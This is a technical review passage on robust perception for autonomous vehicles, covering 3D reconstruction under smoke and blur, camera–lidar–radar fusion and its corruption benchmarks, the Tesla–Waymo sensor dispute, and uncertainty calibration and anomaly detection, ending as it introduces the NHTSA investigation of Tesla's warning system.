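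The newest version, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), starts from DINOv3. A quarter of the layers that compare images use only 16 summary vectors per image instead of all the patches. This change and simpler output layers cut training memory by about 70%. The group could then train the model on 4 million labeled scenes, more than 15 times as many as for VGGT, and on 18 million unlabeled videos. On scenes from the animated film *Sintel*, it reached a $\delta_1$ of 93.5%, compared with 74.1% for the previous best method.

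### Smoke, darkness and blur in RealX3D

Liu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *RealX3D*, measured how degraded images affect these networks. They moved a camera along a rail in 15 rooms, once in good conditions and again after filling the room with smoke, shortening the exposure to a fortieth or placing a reflecting glass plate in front of the lens. Other scenes contain moving objects or were filmed out of focus. The degradations are real recordings except for motion blur, which a program computed from a reconstruction of the scene. A laser scanner measured the true geometry.

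The degraded images prevented COLMAP, the standard structure-from-motion program, from recovering accurate camera positions, so the group computed the true positions from the clean images. The feed-forward networks often succeeded on the degraded images. In the table, the camera score is the share of cameras whose error is below a limit, averaged over all limits up to 5 degrees. The surface score (F1) combines the share of predicted points within 5 cm of a real surface with the share of real surface within 5 cm of a predicted point. The figures are averages over all the kinds of damage.

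| Network | Camera score, clean | Camera score, degraded | Depth error, clean | Depth error, degraded | Surface score, clean | Surface score, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 86.1 | 82.7 | 6.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 22.4 | 14.0 |
| Pi3 | 86.6 | 76.2 | 6.5 cm | 14.3 cm | 38.0 | 22.4 |
| MapAnything | 61.2 | 48.5 | 16.4 cm | 27.7 cm | 78.2 | 55.7 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 89.7 | 59.9 | 5.3 cm | 15.6 cm | 63.6 | 44.1 |

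VGGT's camera score hardly fell, but its depth error more than doubled. The reconstructions generally kept the room's layout but lost fine detail and parts of surfaces. Blur damaged the camera estimates most, while moving objects and reflections were worst for the reconstructed surfaces.

Liu and colleagues conclude that VGGT and Pi3 are the more robust networks, but only the camera scores support this. VGGT and Pi3 lost 38% and 41% of their surface scores, while MapAnything and Depth Anything 3 lost 29% and 31%. MapAnything also reconstructed surfaces far better from degraded images than VGGT did from clean ones. The surface score may matter more for a robot that has to avoid obstacles.

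### Geometry or learned guesses

A network that succeeds where matching fails might be relying on its memory of typical rooms. To find out, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, examined the internal features of DUSt3R (a forerunner of VGGT), VGGT and Depth Anything 3. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the positions of the same point in two images, geometry requires that

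$$x_2^\top F\, x_1 = 0$$

where the matrix $F$ depends only on the two cameras. None of the networks trained to compute $F$, yet a small added network could read it from their features. In VGGT it became readable around layers 12 to 14, just after layers in which some attention heads (parts of a layer that compare patches) match corresponding points. Switching off four of these heads in a single layer made VGGT's camera estimates much worse, while switching off random heads in early or late layers had little effect. The networks therefore do match points, although nobody programmed them to.

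Learned expectations also affect VGGT's results. When the group covered parts of an object in one of two images, about half of VGGT's matching heads still located the hidden points correctly. Its estimate of the camera geometry stayed almost as accurate, while classical methods got clearly worse. This could help with a lens partly covered in mud, but it also means VGGT fills in surfaces it cannot see. In scenes with identical objects arranged in a circle, VGGT could use uneven lighting to tell them apart. When the lighting was also symmetrical, it failed like every other method. These tests used synthetic objects, so they don't show how much VGGT would invent in real smoke.

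Widely spaced views can make matching fail even in clear images. *When Wider Views Fail* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three networks on ten images of a building, taken along an arc that grew from 30 to 360 degrees. Over the full circle, VGGT's surface score was 24 for one building and 9 for another, while Pi3X, an extension of Pi3, scored about 15 for both. Both networks placed several copies of the same building in different positions. VGGT-Ω produced a single building each time and scored 86 and 95. The reference model came from VGGT-Ω itself, using 70 images, which probably inflates its scores but can't explain the other two networks' duplicate buildings.

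### When to trust a camera position

Views that are too close together also cause errors. Parallax is the angle between the lines of sight from two cameras to the same point. When it is small, slight errors in matching the point between images cause large errors in its estimated position. A car that drives 1 m toward an object 20 m ahead and 2 m to the side gets a parallax of only 0.3 degrees. *GeoCond* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) found that VGGT's median error in the relative position and direction of two cameras rose from about 3 degrees at high parallax to 17 degrees when parallax was below 1 degree. Among the low-parallax pairs, 22% had errors above 30 degrees. The confidence that VGGT reports for each pixel gave little warning of these failures.

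GeoCond adds a very small network that estimates how far to trust each pair of cameras. Its main inputs are seven numbers from VGGT's own output. Four describe the geometry: parallax, overlap, distance between the cameras and relative rotation. Two measure how much VGGT revised its estimates of rotation and position during the pass, and the last is its average confidence. Training involves running VGGT on the same images in several different orders. The order should make no difference, so if the predicted direction between two cameras changes, the prediction is unstable. The network learns to predict that instability from a single pass.

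To test the estimate, the group removed camera pairs in order of predicted uncertainty and compared the remaining error with the error left when the worst pairs were removed first. On difficult outdoor scenes, the gap was 0.32 with VGGT's confidence and 0.20 with GeoCond, where 0 would be perfect. GeoCond's gap was 0.21 when it had trained only on indoor scenes.

GeoCond also decides whether to run bundle adjustment, which can improve estimates for well-matched pairs but worsens them for pairs with little overlap. On the outdoor scenes, its decisions avoided the damage from adjusting every pair, but the results were no better than VGGT's unadjusted estimates. The main tests varied viewpoint and overlap, not weather. In dense smoke, GeoCond's estimates of parallax and overlap would come from the same faulty geometry it is supposed to check, so it would have to rely mostly on the signs of instability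 to detect errors.

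## Detecting objects in 3D with several sensors

Cameras estimate distance least reliably in darkness and smoke, so many self-driving cars also carry lidar and radar. Sensor fusion combines data from all three in one network. It helps most when the sensors fail under different conditions, as these do, and the network relies on whichever still works. However, networks often keep relying on a sensor that has failed.

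### What each sensor keeps and loses

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Keep nearby objects, lose contrast and color with distance | Keeps strong nearby echoes, loses weak ones, adds false points | Keeps nearly everything |
| Rain | Keep most detail until drops cover the lens | Loses some road points, adds false ones | Loses some range in heavy rain |
| Snow | Keep vehicles, lose lane markings and curbs | Keeps large objects, records flakes as points | Keeps most echoes unless wet snow covers the sensor |
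| Darkness | Keep lit objects, lose small dark ones in noise | Works as by day | Works as by day |
| Glare | Lose the saturated part of the image | Keeps most points, with some added noise | Works normally |

Radar measures distance by timing the echoes of radio waves, and it also measures speed directly. If an object approaches at speed $v$, the frequency of its echo rises by $2v/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 4 mm and a speed of 20 m/s, the change is 10,000 Hz, which is easy to measure.

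Radar's main weakness is low angular resolution. The narrowest beam that an antenna of width $D$ can form at wavelength $\lambda$ covers an angle of about $\lambda/D$. For a 10 cm antenna at a wavelength of 4 mm, that is 0.04 radians, or 2 m at a distance of 50 m, so the radar may not separate a pedestrian from a parked car beside them. People also return weaker echoes than metal does, and signals that bounce off a guardrail can make the radar detect objects that aren't there.

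A sensor's usefulness depends on distance as well as weather. For a small sample of nuScenes, *DepthFusion* (Ji, Yang and Zhang, 2025) reports an average of 164 lidar points per object within 10 m, but fewer than one between 30 and 50 m. A camera may still show the whole object at that range. Only cameras can capture what is written on signs or the color of a traffic light.

### Fusion in a shared top-down map

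A camera image and a point cloud have no common grid, so a network can't simply stack them. Most current detectors convert both into a map of the ground seen from above, usually called a bird's-eye view. In BEVFusion, the design on which many others build, this works as follows:

1. The lidar branch sorts the points into 3D cells, computes features for them, and merges all the cells above each square of ground.
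2. The camera branch computes features for every image. At each image location $i$, it also predicts a probability $p_{ik}$ for each of a series of distances $k$.
3. The program places a copy of the feature $f_i$ at every one of those distances along the line of sight, scaled by its probability. Each ground square $g$ adds up the copies that fall on it:

$$B(g) = \sum_{(i,k)\,\to\, g} p_{ik}\, f_i$$

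4. Filters combine the two maps, and a final part of the network predicts the boxes.

If a car is 20 m away and the camera branch assigns a probability of 0.7 to 20 m and 0.3 to 24 m, most of the car's feature ends up in the right place on the map. In the dark, the probabilities may spread over ten distances, so the feature becomes a faint streak.

The two maps must also line up. In Ji and colleagues' detector, the map covers 108 m in each direction with 180 squares, so each square is 0.6 m wide. If a bump turns a camera by 1 degree, an object 40 m away shifts by 0.7 m on the camera's map, more than one square. If the camera image is a tenth of a second older than the lidar scan, a car crossing at 15 m/s appears 1.5 m from its lidar points. The network may then detect two objects with low confidence instead of one with high confidence.

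### How a network comes to depend on lidar

Training with all sensors working does little to prepare a network for the failure of one. Suppose the camera branch estimates an object's distance with a typical error of 2 m and the lidar branch with one of 0.1 m. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average weights each estimate in proportion to one over its squared error, so lidar gets 99.75% of the weight. Suppose the lidar then fails and its estimate drops to zero. For a car 40 m away, the camera branch still estimates 40 m, but the combined estimate is 0.1 m. Real networks can combine sensors more flexibly than a fixed average, but training with all sensors working also pushes them to rely on the more accurate one.

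Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, measured how much BEVFusion's accuracy on nuScenes drops when sensors fail. It scored 68.5 mAP with all six cameras and all 32 lidar beams, 64.1 with one camera missing, and 11.3 with all the cameras working but only one lidar beam. The two drops are not directly comparable, because losing 31 beams is a more severe failure than losing one camera. But BEVFormer, which uses no lidar, scores 41.7 on nuScenes, so BEVFusion was clearly making poor use of its six working cameras.

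Comparing versions of a single detector gives a similar result. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, tested their detector, RoboDistill, with cameras alone, lidar alone and both. On clean data the scores were 53.3, 65.1 and 70.5 mAP. When they removed part of the lidar's field of view, the lidar-only version scored 47.33 and the combined version 47.34, so adding cameras made almost no difference. The combined version also scored about 6 points below the camera-only version's 53.3.

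### KITTI-C and nuScenes-C

KITTI-C and nuScenes-C are the standard corruption benchmarks for 3D detection. Both apply artificial corruptions, drawn from a list of 27 with five severities each, to the validation data of an existing dataset. Networks train on the clean data. Unlike visibility in meters, the severity levels have no physical unit, as Song and colleagues note, so a severity of 3 does not correspond to any particular fog density.

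KITTI-C scores only the detection of cars. nuScenes-C covers ten classes and mainly uses the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{mAP} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1 - \min(1, e_k)\big)$$

The five errors $e_k$ measure how wrong the boxes are in position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a car is parked.

DepthFusion-light, the smallest of Ji and colleagues' detectors, scores 73.30 on clean data and averages 68.67 over the corruptions. It keeps 94% of its clean score, compared with 93% for BEVFusion. The table shows where DepthFusion-light loses accuracy.

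| Group | Number of corruptions | Examples | NDS | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight | 72.19 | 98% |
| Sensor | 10 | Fewer lidar points, interference, image noise | 69.16 | 94% |
| Motion | 3 | Blur, fast objects, uncorrected movement of the car | 57.07 | 78% |
| Object | 8 | Missing or distorted points on single objects | 71.01 | 97% |
| Alignment | 2 | Sensors shifted in position or time | 67.24 | 92% |

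The 94% figure overstates the detector's robustness because the five errors are measured only on objects that the detector found, so a missed pedestrian lowers only the mAP half of the score. DepthFusion-light keeps 90% of its mAP. Only 4 of the 27 corruptions are weather, and these lower the detector's NDS by only about one point. In Hahner and colleagues' tests, real dense fog lowered the lidar detectors' average precision for cars by more than 30 points. The metrics and networks differ, but simulated weather with so little effect is probably a poor guide to how a detector performs in real fog.

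On KITTI-C, the same kinds of weather lower detection scores much more. The score of LoGoNet, which combines lidar with a camera, falls from 85.0 to 55.8 in simulated rain.

### MSC-Bench and simultaneous failures

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, put more emphasis on broken sensors. *MSC-Bench* applies 16 corruptions to nuScenes, and six of them damage the cameras and the lidar in separate ways at the same time. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) had already applied weather and other damage to both sensors on the same dataset. For corruption $i$, the *MSC-Bench* resilience score is

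$$RS_i = \frac{\text{NDS}_{i,1} + \text{NDS}_{i,2} + \text{NDS}_{i,3}}{3\,\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the second index is the severity. The next table gives the average over all 16 corruptions for six detectors. The last column multiplies this share by the clean score.

| Detector | Clean NDS | Share kept | NDS under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS-Fusion | 74.0 | 62% | 46.0 |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 60% | 44.0 |
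| CMT | 72.9 | 67% | 49.0 |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 55% | 39.2 |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 60% | 42.6 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 59% | 40.8 |

IS-Fusion is the most accurate detector on clean data, but CMT beats it by 3 points under corruption. The correlation between a detector's clean score and the share of that score kept under corruption is about 0.46, which could easily be chance with only six detectors. BEVFusion keeps 93% of its score on nuScenes-C but 55% here, so a retention figure is of little use without a list of the corruptions tested.

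Camera failures alone did little harm, even though the test removes two to five of the six cameras. Removing lidar beams did much more harm, and removing them while cameras were also failing was among the worst cases. Deleting lidar echoes had little effect while the cameras worked but did serious harm when cameras also failed. Fog and timing errors had little effect at the first two severity levels but caused a sharp drop in performance at the third, which for fog means a visibility of 50 m.

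Ding and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they apply heavy simulated damage to each sensor separately and then to both. These are BEVFusion's mAP scores, starting from 68.5.

| Damage | Cameras only | Lidar only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 65.9 | 63.3 | 58.9 |
| Snow | 63.0 | 64.8 | 56.4 |
| Motion blur | 64.2 | 57.6 | 50.8 |

In every row, the loss from damaging both sensors is larger than the two separate losses added together. For snow, it is 12.1 points, while the separate losses add up to 9.2. When only one sensor is damaged, the other compensates for some of its errors, but real snow affects both at once.

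### Teaching a network to work without a sensor

The simplest remedy is to simulate sensor failure during training. Sensor dropout sets all the lidar features to zero in, say, a tenth of the training examples and all the camera features to zero in another tenth. The labels stay the same, so on the examples without lidar the network can reduce its loss only by learning to detect objects from the cameras. This prepares the network for a sensor that fails completely, but it may not help when fog degrades the lidar, because the lidar features are then wrong instead of absent.

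Ding and colleagues trained detectors with part of the lidar's field of view missing. When the lidar covered only 120 degrees, MetaBEV, an earlier design for damaged sensors, scored 23.3 after ordinary training and 42.7 after training with a restricted view. Ding and colleagues' own detector rose from 29.6 to 45.2, so its lead over MetaBEV shrank from 6.3 points to 2.5. Restricted-view training helped far more than the better design did, though only for a failure that the developers had foreseen. The clean scores listed beside these results match those from ordinary training, so it's unclear whether restricted-view training reduces accuracy when the sensors work properly.

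Other remedies change the network so that it can handle failures it has not practiced. One is to weight each sensor by its estimated quality. Ding and colleagues' detector has three branches, one mainly for cameras, one mainly for lidar and one for both. A small network looks at the features and outputs three weights that add up to 1:

$$F = w_{\text{cam}}F_{\text{cam}} + w_{\text{lidar}}F_{\text{lidar}} + w_{\text{both}}F_{\text{both}}$$

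Ideally, $w_{\text{lidar}}$ falls when the lidar features are abnormal. But in the main experiments this small network was trained only on clean data, so it had to generalize from ordinary variation between scenes to sensor faults. DepthFusion's weights depend instead on distance, which is always known. Beyond 30 m, where lidar points are sparse, DepthFusion-light scores 47.5 mAP and BEVFusion 34.1.

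Ding and colleagues also separate the information that both sensors provide from the information that only one provides. Both can detect a car-sized object in a given square, but only the camera records its color. A shared encoder produces features $s_c$ from the camera map and $s_l$ from the lidar map, and one part of the loss is the average of $(s_c - s_l)^2$. Another part discourages overlap between these shared features and the sensor-specific ones. If fog ruins the shared features from one sensor, those from the other may still be usable.

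These two losses alone made the detector less robust than BEVFusion, because the network can satisfy both by setting the shared features to zero. A temporary detection head that has to find objects using only the shared features solved this problem. The average share of accuracy kept under corruption was 77.4% for the starting design, 74.2% with the losses alone, 78.2% with the extra head and 81.7% for the complete method. With a single lidar beam, the complete method scored 22.8, compared with 11.3 for BEVFusion, but this is still far below what cameras can achieve alone.

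RoboDistill has the highest nuScenes-C scores among the detectors compared here. Its largest version averages 65.5 mAP over the 27 corruptions, or 93% of its clean score, while DepthFusion-light averages 63.1. RoboDistill takes image features from the Segment Anything Model, filters out noise, and trains the lidar branch to match the image branch's class predictions.

However, Song and colleagues first trained the image backbone to rebuild clean driving images from copies with the benchmark's own corruptions. With the ordinary Segment Anything backbone, the detector scored 56.8 in KITTI-C's rain, about the same as LoGoNet, instead of 86.8. Some of those 30 points may come from extra training on driving images. The result still doesn't show how RoboDistill would handle corruptions it was not trained on.

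Fog weakens cameras and lidar together because both rely on light. Adding radar addresses this problem, which none of these designs can solve. Suppose cameras and lidar each miss 20% of cars in fog. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same car only 4% of the time, but if both miss the same distant cars, the figure stays near 20%. A radar that misses 30% of cars for unrelated reasons would cut that 20% to about 6%. KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and *MSC-Bench* test only cameras and lidar, so their scores don't measure this benefit.

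### A test in real fog

In *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) took detectors trained only on KITTI and tested them on 442 real-fog samples from DENSE, a collection of drives in northern Europe that also supplied the scans for SemanticSTF. The table compares the detectors' average precision for cars of moderate difficulty. The real-fog test required less overlap between the predicted and true boxes than KITTI usually does.

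| Detector | Sensors | Clean KITTI | Simulated fog, KITTI-C | Real fog, DENSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | Lidar | 84.4 | 79.5 | 13.8 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 81.6 | 74.1 | 30.5 |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 78.4 | 64.3 | 23.9 |
| Focals Conv-F | Lidar and camera | 85.9 | 44.6 | 4.3 |
| DiffFusion | Lidar and camera | 85.1 | 73.4 | 31.9 |

PV-RCNN was the best of these in simulated fog but the second worst in real fog. Focals Conv-F, which scored highest on clean data, almost stopped working. Its camera was probably part of the problem, since every lidar-only detector in the test did better. SECOND may be too generous a comparison, but Voxel R-CNN, a lidar-only detector more similar in design to Focals Conv-F, still scored 13.2.

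Much of the shortfall in these scores must come from the unfamiliar lidar and roads rather than the fog. PV-RCNN reached 46.0 in dense fog when Hahner and colleagues trained it on clear scans from the same collection.

DiffFusion, He and colleagues' own detector, is built on Focals Conv-F. It restores the image with a diffusion model, detects objects in it, and fills in missing lidar points where those objects should be. It then learns to realign the camera and lidar maps after random shifts. These steps restored the benefit of combining sensors, but the lead over SECOND is only 1.4 points on a few hundred samples. The full system processes 4.3 frames per second on a powerful desktop graphics card.

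### The dispute over camera-only driving

The robotaxi operators Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether a car needs lidar and radar. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Thubron reports in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* that the company claimed its safety results stayed the same or improved. Waymo's current system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

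Tesla argues on technical grounds that extra sensors create conflicts. In August 2025 the head of Uber suggested adding lidar, since a unit now costs about $500. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" and argued that this ambiguity increases risk, as Teslarati reports. Tesla also argues that the cameras already record enough. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said in a January 2026 talk, quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026), that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem". Cost also matters for a company that hopes to build millions of vehicles, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that cameras are cheaper than lidar.

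Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several kinds of sensor "indispensable". Lidar supplies geometry, cameras supply semantic information, and radar measures the speed of objects and can detect them through heavy rain, fog and dust. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that visibility was far better with all three than with any of them removed.

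TechRadar reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called cameras a reasonable choice for roughly matching human drivers, but said that their safety stops improving too early for a car without a driver. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much safer than a person a robotaxi has to be. Dolgov also described a Waymo that drove itself back to its depot after a branch blocked a camera.

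On October 3, 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. Musk said the main remaining problem was how to avoid running over pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, notes that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025, and argues that lidar is the answer. Musk disagrees, saying that cameras can see very well in the dark if the AI works from the photon count (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*).

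Physics partly supports Musk here. Suppose the road returns 100 photons per pixel, and a kitten covers 50 pixels and reflects 5% less light. Those pixels then return 250 fewer photons than the 5,000 expected from the road alone, while random variation in the total is about 71. The signal is 3.5 times the noise, so a good network could use it, especially over several frames. At 20 photons per pixel, the ratio falls to 1.6, and a single frame is no longer enough to distinguish a kitten from random variation. Headlights raise the ratio by adding photons, which better software can't do.

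Lidar can also miss objects. On the 32-beam sensor in nuScenes, objects more than 30 m away get less than one point on average, and a kitten is much smaller than the average object. Newer lidars produce denser scans.

The published tests support part of each company's case. Musk is right that another sensor can make a detector worse. RoboDistill with a damaged lidar scored below its camera-only version, and Focals Conv-F did worse in real fog than detectors without a camera. The camera probably caused the second failure, though, and both failures came from how the network combined the sensors. On clean nuScenes data, adding lidar to RoboDistill's cameras raised its score by 17 points, which supports Waymo's case.

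None of this tests Tesla's claim about data, because nuScenes has only 700 training scenes and Tesla can collect video from millions of cars. The gap could shrink with that much training data, or it could remain at night and in fog. Waymo could provide better evidence, but it gives no figures in its statements about removing sensors.

Results from the road are not yet conclusive. US regulators are investigating Tesla crashes in poor visibility, and Waymo has had a recall, but the two fleets drive in different places and at different hours. Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that nobody can statistically compare Waymo's system with another because the companies don't publish comparable safety measures.

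## Recognizing when the system can no longer see reliably

No remedy works in every condition, and no network can detect a truck that left no trace in the sensor data. A vehicle therefore also has to estimate how reliable its perception is, early enough to slow down or hand over to a driver. The simplest indicator is the confidence score that the network already assigns to each prediction.

### Calibration

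A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the pixels it labels with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, taken over groups of predictions with similar confidence and weighted by group size. Zero is perfect. Suppose a network labels 1,000 pixels of a clear image, 800 with a confidence of 0.95 and 200 with 0.70. If 760 of the first group and 140 of the second are correct, the ECE is zero. In fog, the network labels half the pixels with a confidence of 0.95 and half with 0.70, but only 85% of the first half and 60% of the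 second are correct, so the ECE rises to 10%. Average confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.83, but accuracy fell further, from 90% to 73%.

A network loses calibration in fog because it learns from its training data how often a pattern belongs to a class, and fog changes that frequency. When a grey patch hides a truck, the network still outputs the confidence that was right for such a patch in clear weather.

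### Temperature scaling, ensembles and dropout sampling

Temperature scaling is the cheapest correction. A network computes a score $z_c$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number $T$:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

Temperature scaling divides a network's class scores by a constant $T$, which a developer chooses to minimize cross-entropy on labeled validation images. If two classes differ by 3 in score, the leading one gets a probability of 0.95 at $T = 1$ and 0.88 at $T = 1.5$. The predicted class doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. But a $T$ of 1.5 fitted on clear images stays at 1.5 in fog. If predictions with this score difference were right only 60% of the time in fog, $T$ would have to be about 7.4 to match, and the developer would need labeled foggy images to find that value.

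An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. Because they learned from the same labels, their predictions tend to agree on familiar inputs and may differ on unfamiliar ones. Suppose three networks give "truck" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, and assign the rest to "road". The average probability of "truck" is 0.65, and the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.65 nats, compared with 0.20 if all three had given 0.95. Dropout sampling gets a similar effect from one network. It runs the network several times, switching off a random part of its internal signals each time, and averages the predictions.

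Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, compared methods for estimating uncertainty, but not temperature scaling, on a network with a pretrained SAM2 backbone. They fine-tuned the network on clear Cityscapes images and tested it on the hardest versions of two synthetic datasets, Rainy Cityscapes and Foggy Cityscapes. Their sub-ensemble saves computation by sharing one backbone among ten segmentation heads. Test-time augmentation averages predictions over flipped and resized copies of the image. Evidential learning trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class, and low total evidence means high uncertainty.

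| Method | mIoU: clear | Rain | Fog | ECE: clear | Rain | Fog | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.6 | 46.7 | 54.0 | 0.95% | 5.09% | 3.09% | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8 | 49.0 | 56.5 | 1.76% | 0.84% | 7.46% | 203 ms |
| Dropout sampling | 76.1 | 49.4 | 54.5 | 1.30% | 5.33% | 5.67% | 656 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 74.4 | 45.7 | 51.1 | 0.65% | 7.07% | 4.82% | 315 ms |
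| Evidential learning | 70.8 | 40.9 | 51.0 | 4.97% | 12.24% | 14.26% | 73 ms |

The sub-ensemble was the best calibrated method on clear images, but it was worse calibrated than the plain network in both rain and fog. Test-time augmentation was the best calibrated in rain and the second worst in fog. Good calibration in one kind of weather therefore seems to be a poor predictor of good calibration in another.

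ECE counts every pixel equally, so road, buildings and sky dominate it, whereas mIoU gives each class equal weight. A network can therefore be badly overconfident about riders and still have an ECE of only 5%, even when its mIoU has fallen by 30 points.

Besides calibrated uncertainty, a vehicle needs a way to identify which pixels are wrong. Landgraf and colleagues counted a pixel as uncertain if its entropy was above the median for its image, and measured how many of the wrong pixels this caught. In fog, the sub-ensemble caught 89% and the plain network 80%, but in rain the difference was only 2 points. The sub-ensemble is thus better at locating its errors than at estimating how likely they are. However, the median rule flags half of every image, so flagging pixels at random would catch 50% of the errors. The rule also cannot detect that the whole view has become unreliable, because it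 would flag only half of an image that was completely white with fog.

Dropout sampling and the sub-ensemble are also too slow for a camera that records ten images per second, which leaves 100 ms to process each one. Both methods took more than 300 ms per image on a data-center graphics card.

### ACDC's uncertainty-aware score

Some pixels are unreadable even to people, and ACDC's labels record which ones. Sakaridis and colleagues mark a pixel as invalid if its label changed in the second pass of annotation, which used the video and the clear-day photograph. In the version of the benchmark that uses these marks, a network outputs a class and a confidence for each pixel, and it scores best when its confidence is low on invalid pixels and high on the rest.

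For one class and one confidence threshold, the uncertainty-aware IoU is

$$\text{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}$$

where $TI$ counts the invalid pixels that the network marked as uncertain and $FI$ the valid pixels that it marked as uncertain. The final score, AUIoU, averages this over many thresholds and all classes, so nobody has to pick a threshold.

Suppose a sidewalk has 100 pixels, 30 of them invalid because snow has covered the curb. A network labels 65 of the 70 valid pixels correctly and guesses 10 of the 30 invalid ones correctly. If it labels nothing else as sidewalk, its ordinary IoU is 75/100 = 0.75. If it marks exactly the 30 invalid pixels as uncertain, the score rises to (65 + 30)/100 = 0.95. If it also marks 20 valid pixels that it had labeled correctly, the score drops back to 0.75, so marking everything as uncertain is a poor strategy.

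AUIoU measures whether a network recognizes the limits of the *image*, not its own limits. If a network is about to mislabel a rider whom any person could see, flagging the pixels as uncertain barely improves its score, because they count as $FI$ instead of $FN$. The only benefit is avoiding a false positive for another class. For a car, that warning would be just as useful as one about an ambiguous image, so AUIoU complements a calibration test but cannot replace it.

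### Unknown objects on the road

A network can fail to recognize a clearly visible mattress on the highway because it belongs to none of the 19 classes the network was trained on. Anomaly segmentation scores each pixel by how poorly it fits the known classes.

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the highest class probability. It works badly because probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. If "road" has a class score of 12 and "sidewalk" 9, road gets a probability of 0.95. If the class scores are 5 and 2, the probability is again 0.95, although the pixel resembles both classes much less. Using the highest class score instead keeps that information.

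Stronger methods train the network to detect unknown objects. A program pastes objects such as animals or furniture from everyday photographs into street scenes, and the network learns to give their pixels low scores for every class. Networks like Mask2Former, which divide an image into regions and then classify each region, provide another signal because a pixel that falls outside every region probably belongs to something unknown.

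The two main benchmarks are Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. Fishyscapes combines Cityscapes images containing pasted objects with real photographs of small obstacles. SegmentMeIfYouCan is split into RoadAnomaly21, which has unusual objects anywhere in the scene, and RoadObstacle21, which tests only obstacles on the road ahead. On RoadAnomaly21, the simple probability score reaches an average precision of about 28%, and by 2024 several trained methods had exceeded 90%. However, the test has only 100 images, and many of its objects are large.

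A method with high average precision can still raise many false alarms. Researchers therefore also report the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. If that share is 1%, a two-megapixel image of a normal street contains about 20,000 flagged pixels. Scattered ones are easy to filter out, but flagged pixels often cluster on rare, harmless things like a manhole cover, a heap of leaves, a chalk drawing or the reflection of a shop sign in a puddle.

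These false alarms are hard to avoid because the score measures unfamiliarity, and most unfamiliar things are not dangerous. Restricting the search to the road surface removes many false alarms. Lidar can rule out a chalk drawing because it has no height, but it can't rule out a plastic bag this way, even though the bag is safe to drive over. Fog or a wet road can also make the entire scene unfamiliar to a method trained on clear images, so that a real obstacle no longer stands out.

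### Misses and false alarms

A warning system for poor visibility faces the same trade-off on every frame. Suppose a camera records 10,000 frames, about 17 minutes of video at ten frames per second, and 2% of them are degraded. If a detector catches 95% of the degraded frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones, it finds 190 of the 200 degraded frames and raises 98 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms are false.

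The share of alarms that are real falls as degraded frames become rarer. If only 0.1% of the frames were degraded, the same detector would catch 9 or 10 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Fewer than a tenth of its alarms would then be real, and drivers would soon ignore them.

Errors in consecutive frames aren't independent, because whatever fooled the detector in one frame, such as a pale wall, is usually still there in the next. Waiting for three alarms in a row therefore won't cut the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to one in a million, as it would if the errors were independent. Misses cluster in the same way, so the 10 missed frames could be a single second of driving into the sun with no warning. A per-frame rate is therefore a poor measure of safety unless testers also report how long the misses last.

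### The US investigation of Tesla's warnings

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a warning system of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla added the software, called the degradation detection system, when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough.

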